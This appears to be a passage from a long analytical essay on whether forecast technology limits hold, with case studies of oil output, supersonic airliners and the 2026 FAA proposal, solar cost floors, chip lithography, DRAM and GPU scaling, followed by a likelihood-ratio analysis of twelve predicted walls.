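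The wall held for 48 years before companies bypassed it. Hubbert had published an example of how this could happen. Oil production in Illinois first peaked after 1905, when geologists searched by looking at surface rocks, then declined for 25 years. In 1937 companies began using seismographs, which detect buried structures from reflected vibrations, and by 1940 output had reached a second, much higher peak. Hubbert allowed for a third cycle in Illinois but drew a curve with a single peak for the nation. That was reasonable in 1956, when he had no evidence of when a new method would arrive or how much oil it would add.

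### Why airliners still fly below the speed of sound

Supersonic passenger flight is physically possible. Yeager flew faster than sound in 1947, and Concorde carried passengers at Mach 2 (twice the speed of sound) from 1976 to 2003. Most long-haul airliners today cruise at about Mach 0.85, roughly as fast as a Boeing 747 did in 1970.

Wings run into the same shock waves as propeller blades, though a well-designed swept wing puts off the steep rise in drag until about Mach 0.85. An aircraft that goes right through the speed of sound pays a lasting penalty, because it must keep supplying the energy that its shock waves carry away. Engineers express the result as the ratio of lift to drag. In level flight lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, so

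thrust = weight / (lift-to-drag ratio)

The lift-to-drag ratio was about 17 for a 747 and 7.5 for Concorde at Mach 2, so Concorde needed 2.3 times as much thrust for each tonne it carried. It also weighed 185 tonnes for 100 seats, about twice as much per seat as a 747. Together, these differences meant that Concorde needed about 4.5 times as much energy per seat-kilometre. Its engines were unusually efficient at Mach 2, which offset part of this and leaves the several-fold difference in fuel use that Ayres reported.

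Concorde saved passengers about three and a half hours on each flight between New York and London. Reason's *Trump's FAA Moves To End the 50-Year Ban on Domestic Supersonic Flight* (2026) puts the return fare at $7,000, nearly double that in today's money. If this was $3,500 more than a comfortable seat on a slower aircraft, the seven hours saved on a return trip were worth the extra fare only to someone who valued an hour at more than $500. Enough people did to fill a few aircraft on a few routes, but airlines flew only fourteen Concordes, far too few to repay the cost of designing them.

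In the 1960s, according to Reason, manufacturers assumed that most long-haul flights would eventually be supersonic. That optimistic forecast was wrong. Some people predicted a limit, including Bo Lundberg, the head of Sweden's aeronautical research institute, who argued in the early 1960s that noise and cost would prevent supersonic airliners from succeeding.

Noise was the more obvious problem. Shock waves from different parts of a supersonic aircraft merge on their way down into two sharp jumps in pressure, which people all along the flight path hear as a boom. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) recounts that in 1964 American military jets made 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months to find out what residents would tolerate. Windows broke and people protested. Congress cancelled funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971,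 and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States.

The ban on supersonic flight over land may explain only part of Concorde's failure. Airlines could fly it at full speed over the Atlantic, the best route in the world for selling faster travel at a high price, and it still needed subsidies there. But the ban also shrank the market for any successor, and a manufacturer that sells fewer aircraft must charge more for each. Boeing's Sonic Cruiser is better evidence of whether airlines wanted more speed, because it was designed to fly just below the speed of sound and the ban did not apply to it. Boeing offered it to airlines in 2001, but they preferred lower fuel bills. At the end of 2002 Boeing dropped it in favour of the aircraft that became the 787, which cruises at Mach 0.85.

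### The rule change of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. The order set a deadline of 3 December 2025 (National Law Review, *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, 2026), but the FAA did not publish its proposal until July 2026. The proposal, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (FAA, 2026), would replace the speed limit with a noise limit, allowing aircraft to fly at any speed if the pressure jump at the ground stayed within 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom reached 1.94, nearly eighteen times as much. The FAA still has to write a rule for take-off and landing noise, and it does not expect anyone to apply to certify a new airliner based on the first rule alone. It aims to finish both rules by mid-2027 (AIN, 2026).

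The proposal relies on an effect called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air, so a shock wave heading down into warmer air bends upwards, and if the aircraft is slow enough, the wave turns back before reaching the ground. Boom Supersonic, an American start-up, demonstrated this with its XB-1 test aircraft in February 2025. But in still air, the aircraft must fly slower than the speed of sound at ground level, about 340 metres a second. Sound travels at 295 metres a second at cruising height, so the limit there is about Mach 1.15. A flight of 4,000 kilometres, about the distance from New York to Los Angeles, would take 3.3 hours at that speed instead of 4.4. Passengers would save about an hour, but the aircraft would still need extra fuel to overcome the drag from its shock waves.

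NASA is trying a different approach with the X-59. Its long, thin shape keeps the shock waves from merging, so people on the ground should hear a thump instead of a boom. It first flew in October 2025, and NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026) reports that it passed the speed of sound on 5 June 2026. El Cronista's *NASA's experimental X-59 aircraft has flown faster than the speed of sound* (2026) reports that it reached Mach 1.53 in September. The X-59 is a research aircraft and will never carry passengers. The FAA's proposal would bar airliners from using its technique over land if the thump exceeded 0.11 pounds per square foot, and the agency does not expect an international standard for quieter booms before 2031.

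Reason reports that Boom has 130 orders and pre-orders from airlines for its planned airliner, and that its chief executive spoke in 2021 of eventually selling tickets for $100. Pre-orders are weak evidence of demand, because an airline can usually drop one at little cost. More than a dozen airlines took options on Concorde in the 1960s, but only British Airways and Air France, both then state-owned, bought it.

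## How often have forecast limits been wrong?

Nobody seems to have published a list of predicted technology limits and their outcomes. The cases covered so far can't show how often such predictions were wrong, because people remember lithography and clock frequency for the way they turned out. But researchers have compiled large collections of cost assumptions, performance records and old forecasts, which partly answer the question.

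### Cost floors for solar power

Energy modellers have predicted limits in unusually large numbers. Economists who study climate policy use computer models to find the cheapest mix of power sources decades ahead. Many of these models include Wright's law, which has the cost of a technology fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = B × X^(−w)

X is the total produced so far, and researchers fit B and w to past data. If w is 0.32, each doubling of X cuts the cost by 20 percent. In a model, this can create a runaway loop in which cheaper panels lead to more building, which makes panels cheaper still. Many models also assume that planners know future prices and so build early to get the savings. Modellers therefore often add a floor cost, below which the cost cannot fall.

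Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, compared the real cost of solar power systems with cost floors that modellers had reported between 1997 and 2020. The real cost had repeatedly fallen below these floors, and the researchers knew of no empirical evidence for having them. They also looked at 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how fast solar systems would get cheaper between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6 percent a year and were all below 6 percent, but the actual rate was 15 percent. Over ten years, a 2.6 percent annual fall brings a system's cost down to 77 percent of its original price, while a 15 percent fall brings it down to 20 percent.

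These 2,905 errors are closer to one error than to thousands, since they all concern the same technology in the same decade and come from teams in a single comparison project. The teams also called their results "projections" to signal that they were not forecasts. And a floor cost is an odd sort of predicted wall. It has a level but no date, and modellers may have added it mainly because the model gives implausible results without it. (Some floor must exist, since someone has to make the glass and bolt the panels down.)

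Solar power is also an unusually good case for optimists. According to Way and colleagues, the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant, while a select few, including transistors, optical fibres, solar panels and batteries, have become exponentially cheaper. Capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground is no cheaper after fifty years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. A modeller who assumed a minimum cost for nuclear power would probably never have seen the actual cost fall below it. Forecasts for the select few still seem too pessimistic. *The future arrived early* (2025), from pv magazine, reports that solar modules and batteries are still improving faster than projected.

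### How often does progress stop?

Performance records are another way to approach the question. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, studied 28 areas of technology and found that performance in every one fitted an exponential trend well. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) gives the range of improvement rates as 3.1 to 65 percent a year, so performance doubles about every 23 years in the slowest area and in less than 18 months in the fastest.

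All 28 trends were exponential, but this is weak evidence that limits that stop progress are rare, because the sample makes them hard to find. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) report in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* that the areas researchers have measured contain less than 15 percent of American patents. Measuring a trend takes decades of records, and people are more likely to keep records of something that is improving.

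Each area also combines many designs that do the same job, so a limit that stopped one design disappears from the data once another takes over. For example, *Big and Small* (2010) describes how, from 1930, each type of particle accelerator reached exponentially higher energies until it hit a limit and a new type replaced it. Overall, energy grew by a factor of 10 billion in 60 years, or tenfold every six years. A list of record energies might therefore show no limits, even though each type of accelerator reached one.

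AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) gives nearly the opposite impression. Jeffrey Heninger looked at eleven data series, including the length of bridges, the efficiency of steam plants and the land speed record. He counted 23 periods of progress, lasting 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, lasting 21 years on average, so the measures spent about 45 percent of the time on plateaus. He even found two slowdowns in accelerator energy, one of them 20 years long. Heninger identified the plateaus by eye, without statistical tests, and took many of the series from a project on sudden jumps in technology, which makes long flat stretches likely. At least 14 of the 18 plateaus ended before the data did, so most of them were not permanent limits.

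In 2005, two marketing professors, Sood and Tellis, asked whether competing technologies follow a single S-curve. In 14 technologies from four markets, they found irregular steps, with long periods of no improvement followed by sudden gains. Gas-discharge lamps, for example, stagnated and lost their lead to arc lamps, then regained it after almost 20 years with a large improvement. For most of that time, a forecast that gas-discharge lamps had reached their limit would have seemed correct.

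The two later ran a larger test with two statisticians. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) covered 25 technologies in six markets, recording the best product on sale each year. The researchers held back the last five years of data and tested how well several formulas predicted them. An exponential trend had a median error of 0.45 (zero would be perfect) and a logistic S-curve 0.27. Assuming no change did better than both, at 0.24. Only the researchers' own model, which alternates improvements with periods of no change, did better still, at 0.20. Adding facts about each technology to the exponential trend cut its error to 0.30, still worse than assuming no change.

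The best product on sale often stays the same for several years even when the technology hasn't reached its limit, so a forecast of "no change" is likely to be right over five years but not over thirty. The usual time between improvements also varies a lot between technologies. By the model's estimates, it was almost 20 years for incandescent bulbs and little more than one for magnetic disks. A decade without improvement would be normal for bulbs, but for disks it would be strong evidence that something had gone wrong.

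Even engineers who work on the same component may disagree about its limit. Clayton Christensen studied the heads that read and write data in disk drives. Manufacturers switched from heads made of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, to thin-film heads at quite different points, and some that stayed with ferrite achieved far better performance with it than others had thought possible. He concluded that an S-curve could flatten for one firm while it kept rising for another, partly because firms that expected a limit stopped working on the old technology. Henderson reports that Christensen thought disk-drive components were "too complex" to forecast accurately.

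### Scoring old forecasts

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Technical expertise helped only slightly, and expertise in the specific subject did not help at all. The paper also compared predictions that things would stay the same with predictions of change, the nearest thing to a direct test of pessimists against optimists, and found no significant difference in accuracy.

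That result is slight evidence against the idea that predictions of limits are usually wrong and predictions of progress are usually right. But expecting no change is not quite the same as predicting a limit. Someone in 1900 might have expected farmers to keep using horses without believing that tractors were impossible.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Neither attribute distinguishes predicted limits from predicted advances. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) set out to check at least 400 more forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, again comparing methods,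 time frames and subject areas.

The rules for this kind of scoring probably exclude many predicted limits. *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (New Space Economy, 2026) explains that a forecast could be scored only if it named a technology, a predicted event and a time frame. The researchers used 2,016 documents to check whether the events had happened. "X-ray machines will replace optical ones by 1990" could be scored. The rules would exclude "Light will never print lines finer than 1 µm" because it names no event or date, even though a single finer line would disprove it.

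### Why the counts don't give a base rate

The base rate is the share of predicted limits that turn out wrong, and a forecaster could start from it before looking at the details of a new case. It is hard to estimate because the cases people write about are not a representative sample. If experts predict 100 limits and half of them fall, historians might write about 20 of the limits that fell, because they make good stories, and only 5 of those that held. Predictions would then be wrong in 80 percent of the written cases.

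Henderson cites cases where an old technology improved greatly when a rival threatened it: iceboxes against electric refrigerators, steam locomotives against diesels, and gas lighting against Edison's lamps. The rival still won in all three. These cases are good evidence that a mature technology can improve more than people expect. They don't show how often this happens, because people who doubt technology limits pick out surprising cases like these.

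Repeated forecasts distort the count in the same direction, because people can predict a technology's end many times before it happens. If experts predict every year for 20 years that a method is about to end, and it ends in the twentieth year, 19 of the 20 forecasts were false alarms, even though the method had a limit all along. Optical lithography, the only technology in Henderson's plot of failed predictions, could count as one failure, as four (one for each limit that experts named), or as dozens (one for each forecast).

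Forecasts of a limit can also be self-fulfilling, as some were in disk drives, and so can forecasts of growth. Sood and colleagues cite Gordon Moore's view that his law drove chipmakers to invest heavily to reach the predicted performance early. To tell whether a forecast affected its own outcome, a researcher would need to know how much money went into the technology after it was made, and companies rarely publish that in enough detail.

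The result also depends on when the researcher stops counting. According to AI Impacts, the record height for a structure barely rose for 46 years after 1963. A survey in 2000 would have counted this as a limit that held, but by 2010 the plateau had ended. Hubbert's forecast for American oil would have counted as a success for 48 years.

### The walls that forecasters missed

Even a reliable count of failed predictions would cover only one of two errors. Forecasters can announce a limit that does not hold, or they can expect growth to continue and miss a limit that does. The two errors have separate rates:

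false-alarm rate = predicted limits that fell / all predicted limits

missed-wall rate = stalls that nobody predicted / all stalls

| | Forecast of a limit | Forecast of continued growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress stopped | American oil output after 1970 | Clock frequency after 2004 |
| Progress continued | Optical lithography at 1.44 µm | Solar costs, 2010 to 2020, using Wright's law |

The false-alarm rate compares the two cases in the left-hand column, and the missed-wall rate compares the two in the top row. One rate can be low while the other is high. For example, someone who never predicts a limit raises no false alarms but misses every wall.

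Whether a forecast predicts a limit depends largely on which formula the forecaster chooses. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the methods, groups common formulas into S-curves, exponential growth laws and experience curves such as Wright's law. Fitting an S-curve always produces a ceiling, even when the data show no sign of one, while the other two never do. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, also identifies biases in the standard way of estimating S-curves.

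Formulas that assume no limit have sometimes predicted costs well. One forecast from 2010 used Wright's law to predict solar costs in 2020, and Way and colleagues say it was far more accurate than any of the energy models' projections. They also describe a test of their version of Wright's law on 50 technologies, with about 6,000 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead. Each forecast used no cost data from after its starting date, but it did use the amount of production that followed. The errors were about as large as the method had predicted. If costs had often stopped falling suddenly, the forecasts should have been too optimistic more often than they were. This is reasonable evidence that such stops were uncommon in this group, but the group includes only technologies with usable cost records.

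Other forecasts were too optimistic. Sood and colleagues found that magnetic storage took 28 months to double its performance, not the 18 months of the popular version of Moore's law. Disk makers had not reached a limit, but at this rate performance improves roughly 20-fold in ten years, while the law predicts about 100-fold.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002) found that fewer than half had arrived on time. According to Open Philanthropy, Albright had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale and counted it as accurate if the average rating was good enough. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication passed, far more than in other fields. Some of the other forecasts may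 have failed because Kahn and Wiener missed technical limits, and others because nobody wanted the product or it cost too much.

### What a usable data set would need

A researcher who wanted both rates would have to choose the technologies before knowing how their forecasts turned out. One option is to take every technology that a set of trade journals covered regularly in, say, 1970, and record the measure, level, date and reason for each limit predicted in those journals over the next 30 years. Two people should then judge separately whether engineers extended the method, bypassed the limit or stopped there. Ideally, they would decide what each forecast had claimed without knowing the outcome, but that is difficult with a technology as famous as optical lithography.

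To find plateaus that nobody predicted, a researcher would have to list the plateaus in performance records and then search earlier literature for predictions of each one. Heninger's 18 plateaus would be a start. He lists possible causes, including physical limits, regulation and research money moving elsewhere during the Second World War, but does not say whether anyone predicted each plateau.

Limits whose date has not arrived should stay in the data as undecided. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They use survival analysis, which estimates the chance of an event in each year from the patients still at risk that year. The same method would give the chance that a limit is broken within five, ten or 20 years of the forecast, which is more useful than a single percentage. It would also need to treat all the forecasts about one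 technology as a group, so that the many forecasts about lithography did not dominate the results.

Even a careful study would give only a rough answer. If half of all predicted limits fall, a sample of 30 independent technologies would put the rate between about 32 and 68 percent, and a sample of 100 would narrow that to between 40 and 60 percent. The semiconductor roadmaps, with their dated "red bricks", would easily supply many forecasts, but all from one industry.

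## Which markers told falling walls from standing ones?

Even without a reliable base rate, a forecaster can ask whether the limits that fell looked different beforehand from those that held. Of the twelve predicted limits in the table below, seven fell (three were extended and four bypassed) and five held. The table lists processors under the power limit that Borkar forecast in 1999, because nobody forecast the resulting stall in clock frequency. American oil counts as held because output stayed below its 1970 peak for 48 years.

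The last column gives the weakest assumption behind each prediction. An entry begins with "Practice" if the assumption was about a way of working that the industry could have changed at the time.

| Predicted wall | Outcome | Whose limit | Alternatives at the time | Incentive | Weakest assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Propeller efficiency, 40% beyond 500 mph | Bypassed | Method | Working: jet engines | Strong | Practice: blades stay thick |
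| Optical lithography, 1.44 µm | Extended | Method | Working: X-rays, electron beams | Strong | Practice: focus needs a wide margin |
| Transistor insulator, a few atoms thick | Bypassed | Method | Working: other insulators | Strong | Practice: same material |
| Wheat supply, 1931 | Extended | Method | Working: nitrate from air | Strong | Practice: little new farmland |
| Solar power, modellers' cost floors | Extended | Method | Working: cheaper manufacturing | Strong | Practice: factories stop getting cheaper |
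| Single-junction solar cell, 33.7% | Bypassed | Method | On paper: stacked cells | Modest | Definition: one junction |
| Light microscope, about 200 nm | Bypassed | Method | None | Modest | Definition: whole sample shines at once |
| Processor power, 100–200 watts | Held | Method | Working: several cores | Strong | Demand: buyers refuse costly cooling |
| American oil, peak by about 1970 | Held | Method | Working: fractured vertical wells | Strong | Practice: same extraction methods |
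| Supersonic airliners, unprofitable | Held | Function | None | Weak | Demand: few passengers pay for speed |
| Heat engines, Carnot's bound | Held | Function | None | Strong | None known |
| Wind turbines, 59.3% of the wind's power | Held | Function | None | Modest | Definition: wind through the rotor's area |

These are cases that people found worth writing about, so seven out of twelve is not an estimate of how often walls fall in general. The table is useful only for comparing the two groups.

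### Method or function

All seven walls that fell were limits of a particular method. Three of the five that held, including Carnot's bound on heat engines, were limits on the function itself, whatever the method.

Whether a limit belonged to a particular method looks like the best of the four markers, but part of its success comes from the definitions. Engineers can bypass only a method's limit, so the four bypasses among the seven falls had to fit the marker. Only the other three falls, in lithography, wheat and solar costs, test it, and three cases are too few to show much.

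Processors and oil are the strongest counterexamples to this marker. Both limits applied to a particular method, yet both held. Oil companies did find another way to extract the oil, but anyone who in 1970 had planned on their finding it soon would have waited decades. When a limit applies to a method, there may be a way around it, but the marker can't be used to predict when it will be found.

Whether a wall fell also depends on who defines the technology's function. Chipmakers bypassed the power limit almost at once by adding cores, if a processor's function is to do as many calculations as possible, but the wall mostly held if its function is to finish one ordinary program sooner, because many programs cannot be split among cores. Kressel takes a broad view of computing's function in an essay published by the OECD. He accepts that the shrinking of transistors is reaching physical limits,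 but calls fears of stagnation in computing premature because other innovations keep raising what computers can do. He also warns against judging a whole field by a single metric.

That seems right as a description of computing, but it is too loose as a forecasting rule, because if a function is described broadly enough, no limit will ever seem to hold. If Concorde's function was to let people in London and New York talk face to face on the same day, then video calls bypassed the sound barrier. Likewise, if the function of wind turbines is to produce electricity from wind, then bigger rotors got round Betz's limit.

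A forecaster can avoid this problem by writing the function down before the outcome is known, in one sentence that names a user and a measure. In 2003 that sentence could have been "the time an office computer takes to finish a program that can't be split" or "calculations per second for each dollar a laboratory spends". Either would have allowed a clear verdict ten years later. A forecaster who chose between them only in the tenth year could pick the one that gave the verdict they wanted.

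### Incentive

The incentive was strong for five of the seven walls that fell (71 percent) and three of the five that held (60 percent). Those shares are too close for the marker to be much use.

Clock frequency is the strongest counterexample to financial incentive as a marker of which limits would fall. Faster clocks helped every buyer, and chipmakers advertised their processors by the gigahertz, so they had a very strong reason to keep raising frequency. But spending more could not change the thermal physics of an ordinary transistor, which at room temperature needs at least 60 millivolts of gate voltage to cut leakage current tenfold. Chipmakers could also make other improvements that buyers wanted, and they spent the money on those instead.

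Markov notes that near-term obstacles in chipmaking come down to costs and capital, and that growing markets for electronics have tended to remove them. This suggests using strong incentives as a marker more narrowly. They probably help when the obstacle is money, such as the cost of a new factory, but much less when nobody knows what technology would overcome the limit.

Forecasters can at least see spending in advance, but they can infer little from it about timing. Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, approved $200 million for EUV lithography in 1992. The first electronic devices with chips made with EUV went on sale in 2019, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024).

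A weak incentive may be a more informative marker than a strong one. Supersonic airliners are the only entry in the table where few buyers wanted the advance at its price, and they never caught on. This is a single case, but the mechanism is obvious, since nobody keeps paying engineers to overcome a limit that customers don't mind.

### Ten prospective solutions

In a 2021 forecast of chip scaling, a writer known as Veedrac argued that claims about physical limits greatly understated the room left for improvement. *Predicting GPU Performance*, by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reports that he estimated a 20- to 100-fold gain in transistor density, depending on whether chipmakers manage to stack circuits in layers.

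Memory was an important part of Veedrac's argument. Computers keep the data they are working on in DRAM, which stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. DRAM improved exponentially until about 2010 and then nearly stalled, because the capacitors can't shrink much further and still hold enough charge. Veedrac listed several possible replacements, including one that stores bits by pushing carbon nanotubes together and apart. He didn't claim to know which would succeed, but he thought it almost inevitable that one would, because there were so many candidates and the need was so great.

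Four years later, he reviewed his predictions. He had been right that people would spend far more on computing. But the density of the most advanced chips had risen only about 35 percent, while his trend line, a doubling every two and a half years, implied at least a threefold gain. He wrote the review shortly before chips from the next generation of factories went on sale, so the comparison came at a low point in the trend. Little had been heard of the new memories, especially after the failure of 3D XPoint, one of the few to reach the market. DRAM had kept improving at its slow pace, roughly doubling in ten years, and its makers had a plausible plan to build its cells upwards.

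Veedrac concluded that he had overestimated how much it helps to have ten prospective solutions to one problem. He had tried to allow for the very bad base rate of novel nanotechnologies, but had allowed too little. He also thought he had underrated the most ordinary solution, continuing to improve DRAM. He still believes that memory can get much better in principle. This is one person judging his own work after only four years, but it is useful partly because the demand he expected did arrive. The AI boom created enormous demand for memory, and chipmakers met it mostly by stacking ordinary DRAM.

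Others had made the same mistake earlier. A writer for the electronics magazine EEJournal recalls that two start-ups convinced him in the 1980s that ferroelectric memory would soon replace DRAM. In the early 2000s he expected magnetic memory to challenge DRAM. He found that for half a century every rival had been either slower or more expensive. Handy (2025), a memory market analyst, attributes this to economies of scale. They determine which memories are viable, and the more expensive ones end up in niches. A new memory is expensive because it starts with small production runs, and its high price keeps production from growing.

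That shared obstacle explains why ten candidates can be worth little more than a few. Suppose each has a 2 percent chance of replacing DRAM. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18 percent

and with twenty candidates it is 33 percent. Now suppose instead that there is only a 10 percent chance that any newcomer can get past DRAM's advantage of scale, and that if it is possible, each candidate has a 20 percent chance of doing so. Each one still has a 2 percent chance overall, but the probability that at least one succeeds is

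0.10 × (1 − 0.80¹⁰) = 9 percent

and another ten candidates raise it only to about 10 percent. The numbers are invented, but the ceiling is general. If every pathway has to pass through the same gate, adding pathways cannot raise the odds above the chance that the gate opens.

### Working in a laboratory, or only on paper

Counting only the alternatives that already worked on a small scale helps somewhat in telling which limits would fall. Of nine such alternatives to the methods in the table, five eventually succeeded: jet engines, new transistor insulators, multicore processors, fracturing and EUV. Four did not: X-ray lithography with shadow masks, electron beams that draw the pattern, electron beams projected through a mask, and nitrate made with electric arcs. Ideas that were little more than proposals also have a mixed record. Tandem solar cells eventually worked, while 157-nanometre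 light and denser immersion liquids, both meant to extend optical lithography, failed in development.

A working demonstration can settle little, as a vote in December 1998 shows. MIT Technology Review's *Chips Go Nano* (1999) describes how about 120 specialists from the American chip industry met to narrow down the successors to optical lithography. They ranked EUV first, Lucent's Scalpel second and IBM's X-rays third. Scalpel projected electrons through a mask, and Lucent's test machine had made features as small as 40 nanometres in 1997, while the EUV consortium's test system had reached about 80. Lucent's programme manager said that most rivals needed several breakthroughs and that Scalpel needed only one, in its mask. EUV also had a mask problem, because nobody knew how to repair the defects.

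A forecaster who compared demonstrated resolution, or counted the breakthroughs each technology still needed, would have picked Scalpel. Lucent hoped to sell a commercial Scalpel system by 2002, but the technology never reached volume production. The voters' first choice did win, but two decades later. Meanwhile, chipmakers passed the 100-nanometre barrier with light and then used immersion in water, an option the magazine had not described.

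The textbook chapter *Alternative Lithography Techniques*, written while EUV was still in development, similarly lists shadow-mask X-rays, EUV, direct writing with electrons or light, electron projection and ion projection, none of which was then ready for manufacturing. Only EUV went on to print the finest layers of mass-produced chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Waiting for Next Generation Lithography* later reported that EUV, multi-beam electron machines and nanoimprint, which stamps the pattern, were all behind schedule, and that immersion lithography was still the main production method.

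The number of pathways counted depends on how they are labeled. EUV was first called "soft X-ray projection lithography". VerWey recounts that its researchers renamed it in 1993, partly to distance it from X-ray lithography, which had not worked, and to make it sound like an extension of deep ultraviolet, which had. Someone counting pathways in 1992 could reasonably have listed one X-ray method with two variants, and a year later might have counted two separate methods, even though the laboratory work had not changed.

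A better measure than the count is how far an alternative still falls short on what buyers care about most. X-ray and electron-beam machines achieved finer resolution than optical ones but exposed far too few wafers an hour. Putting several cores on a chip, however, needed no new physics and no new factory. Researchers can make the same comparison for devices that hardly exist, using calculated figures instead of measurements. *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking* (2013) did this for a large group of proposed successors to CMOS, the standard silicon transistor technology, using one method to estimate circuit area, switching time and energy. It conjectured that future chips would still consist mostly of CMOS, with a few of the new devices doing specialised jobs. Mainstream processors have so far used the new devices even less than it conjectured.

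Roadmaps can go wrong in the same way. Markov cites one from 2004 that forecast quantum computers with 50 physical qubits, their basic units of information, by 2012. IBM announced a 50-qubit machine in 2017, five years later than forecast. Markov attributes such optimism to people assuming solutions long before anyone had developed and tested them.

### Did the forecaster treat practice as a constant?

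In 1986 researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories asked the US government to support work on what became EUV. According to VerWey, one reviewer objected that silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 µm. Within twenty years, chipmakers were selling chips with smaller features. The reviewer had assumed that what chips needed at the time would not change.

Most of the forecasts that failed treated current practice as fixed. Experts in 1977 assumed that chipmakers would keep needing the same depth of focus, Crookes assumed a fixed limit on the land farmers could plough, and energy modellers assumed a price below which manufacturers could not go. An assumption about practice was the weakest one behind five of the seven walls that fell, but only one of the five that held.

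Hubbert's forecast assumed that extraction methods would stay fixed, and it was right for decades before they changed enough to overturn it. That assumption is dangerous over a long enough period, but it can be sensible over ten or twenty years. The assumption about thick blades was the weak point in Dickinson's calculation, but it was jets that broke his limit, and they would have done so even if he had been exactly right about the blades.

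A forecaster can check for this kind of assumption before the outcome is known by listing every parameter in the calculation, who controls it, and how it has moved so far. The table gives this information for the main parameters of four forecasts, including one that nobody can judge yet.

| Forecast | Parameter | Who controls it | What was known at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lithography, 1977 | Aperture, 0.167 | Lens makers | A limit of mirror machines; lenses could go higher |
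| Lithography, 1977 | Depth of focus, three times the resolution | Chipmakers | A working rule of factories |
| Lithography, 1977 | k1, 1.0 | Chipmakers and resist makers | Depended on process control |
| Oil, 1956 | Recoverable total, 150–200 billion barrels | Oil companies, within geology | Hubbert had just raised it for better recovery |
| Processors, 1999 | Power per chip, 100–200 watts | Computer makers and buyers | Had risen for years |
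| Processors, 1999 | Millivolts per tenfold leakage | Nobody, at a given temperature | At least 60 at room temperature, from thermal physics |
| GPUs, Epoch AI | Smallest transistor, about 0.7 nm | Nobody, for this kind of transistor | About the width of a few atoms |
| GPUs, Epoch AI | Transistors per core | Chip designers | Lowest so far 600,000; about 2.4 million in AI chips |
| GPUs, Epoch AI | No stacked circuits | Chipmakers | Flash memory already had over 100 layers |

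Chipmakers controlled two of the parameters in the lithography forecast and wanted finer lines more than anyone, which should have been a warning that the limit might not hold. They had not needed to improve their focusing while the machines were still coarse, so past practice was a poor guide to what they could do when they had to. In the formula for the leakage figure, by contrast, engineers can change only the temperature.

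The next step is to change each movable parameter by as much as it has changed in the past decade, or by a plausible amount if there is no record, and recalculate the limit. Hubbert did this with his total for recoverable oil, and his conclusion held despite a large error in that total. Anyone with the formula could have seen that the lithography forecast of 1.44 µm would have failed the same check. Henderson similarly advises managers to combine analysis of a technology's physical potential with a willingness to question the industry's common wisdom.

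The forecast for GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, is better suited to this check than most forecasts. Epoch AI fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the progress in their peak speed. It then assumed that transistors stop shrinking at about 0.7 nanometres and that the number of transistors per core cannot go much below its historical minimum. On those assumptions, peak speed levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second. The median dates are 2030 for the end of shrinking and 2033 for the limit on cores.

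Epoch AI lists these assumptions as limitations, and says that designers might well use fewer transistors per core once they can no longer make transistors smaller. It also measures speed in operations on 32-bit numbers, but AI chips increasingly use shorter numbers that take fewer transistors. Speed on 32-bit numbers could therefore level off when predicted while the chips keep getting faster at the work people buy them for.

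### A likelihood ratio from twelve cases

A likelihood ratio measures how much a marker should change someone's mind. Here it is the share of fallen walls that had the marker, divided by the share of standing walls that had it. A forecaster multiplies it by the odds held beforehand:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Take the marker "the weakest assumption was current practice". Five of the seven fallen walls had it, and one of the five standing ones:

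(5/7) / (1/5) = 0.714 / 0.2 = 3.6

A forecaster who initially gave a wall a 50 percent chance of falling (even odds) would raise that to 78 percent (3.6 to 1). One who started at 25 percent (1 to 3) would move to 54 percent.

The processor entry is doubtful, though. The table puts its weakest assumption under demand, since buyers would not pay for extreme cooling. But cooling is also a practice that manufacturers can change, and for AI they have changed it. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can draw 700 watts, several times what Borkar thought realistic for a processor. With that single entry recoded as practice, two of the five standing walls have the marker:

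(5/7) / (2/5) = 0.714 / 0.4 = 1.8

Changing this one debatable label halves the strength of the evidence. A forecaster who started from even odds now reaches only 64 percent, and one who started at 25 percent reaches 37 percent. Reclassifying oil has a larger effect. Companies did eventually bypass that limit, so oil could count as a wall that fell. Under the original coding, no standing wall would then have the marker, and the likelihood ratio would be infinite, which twelve cases are too few to support.

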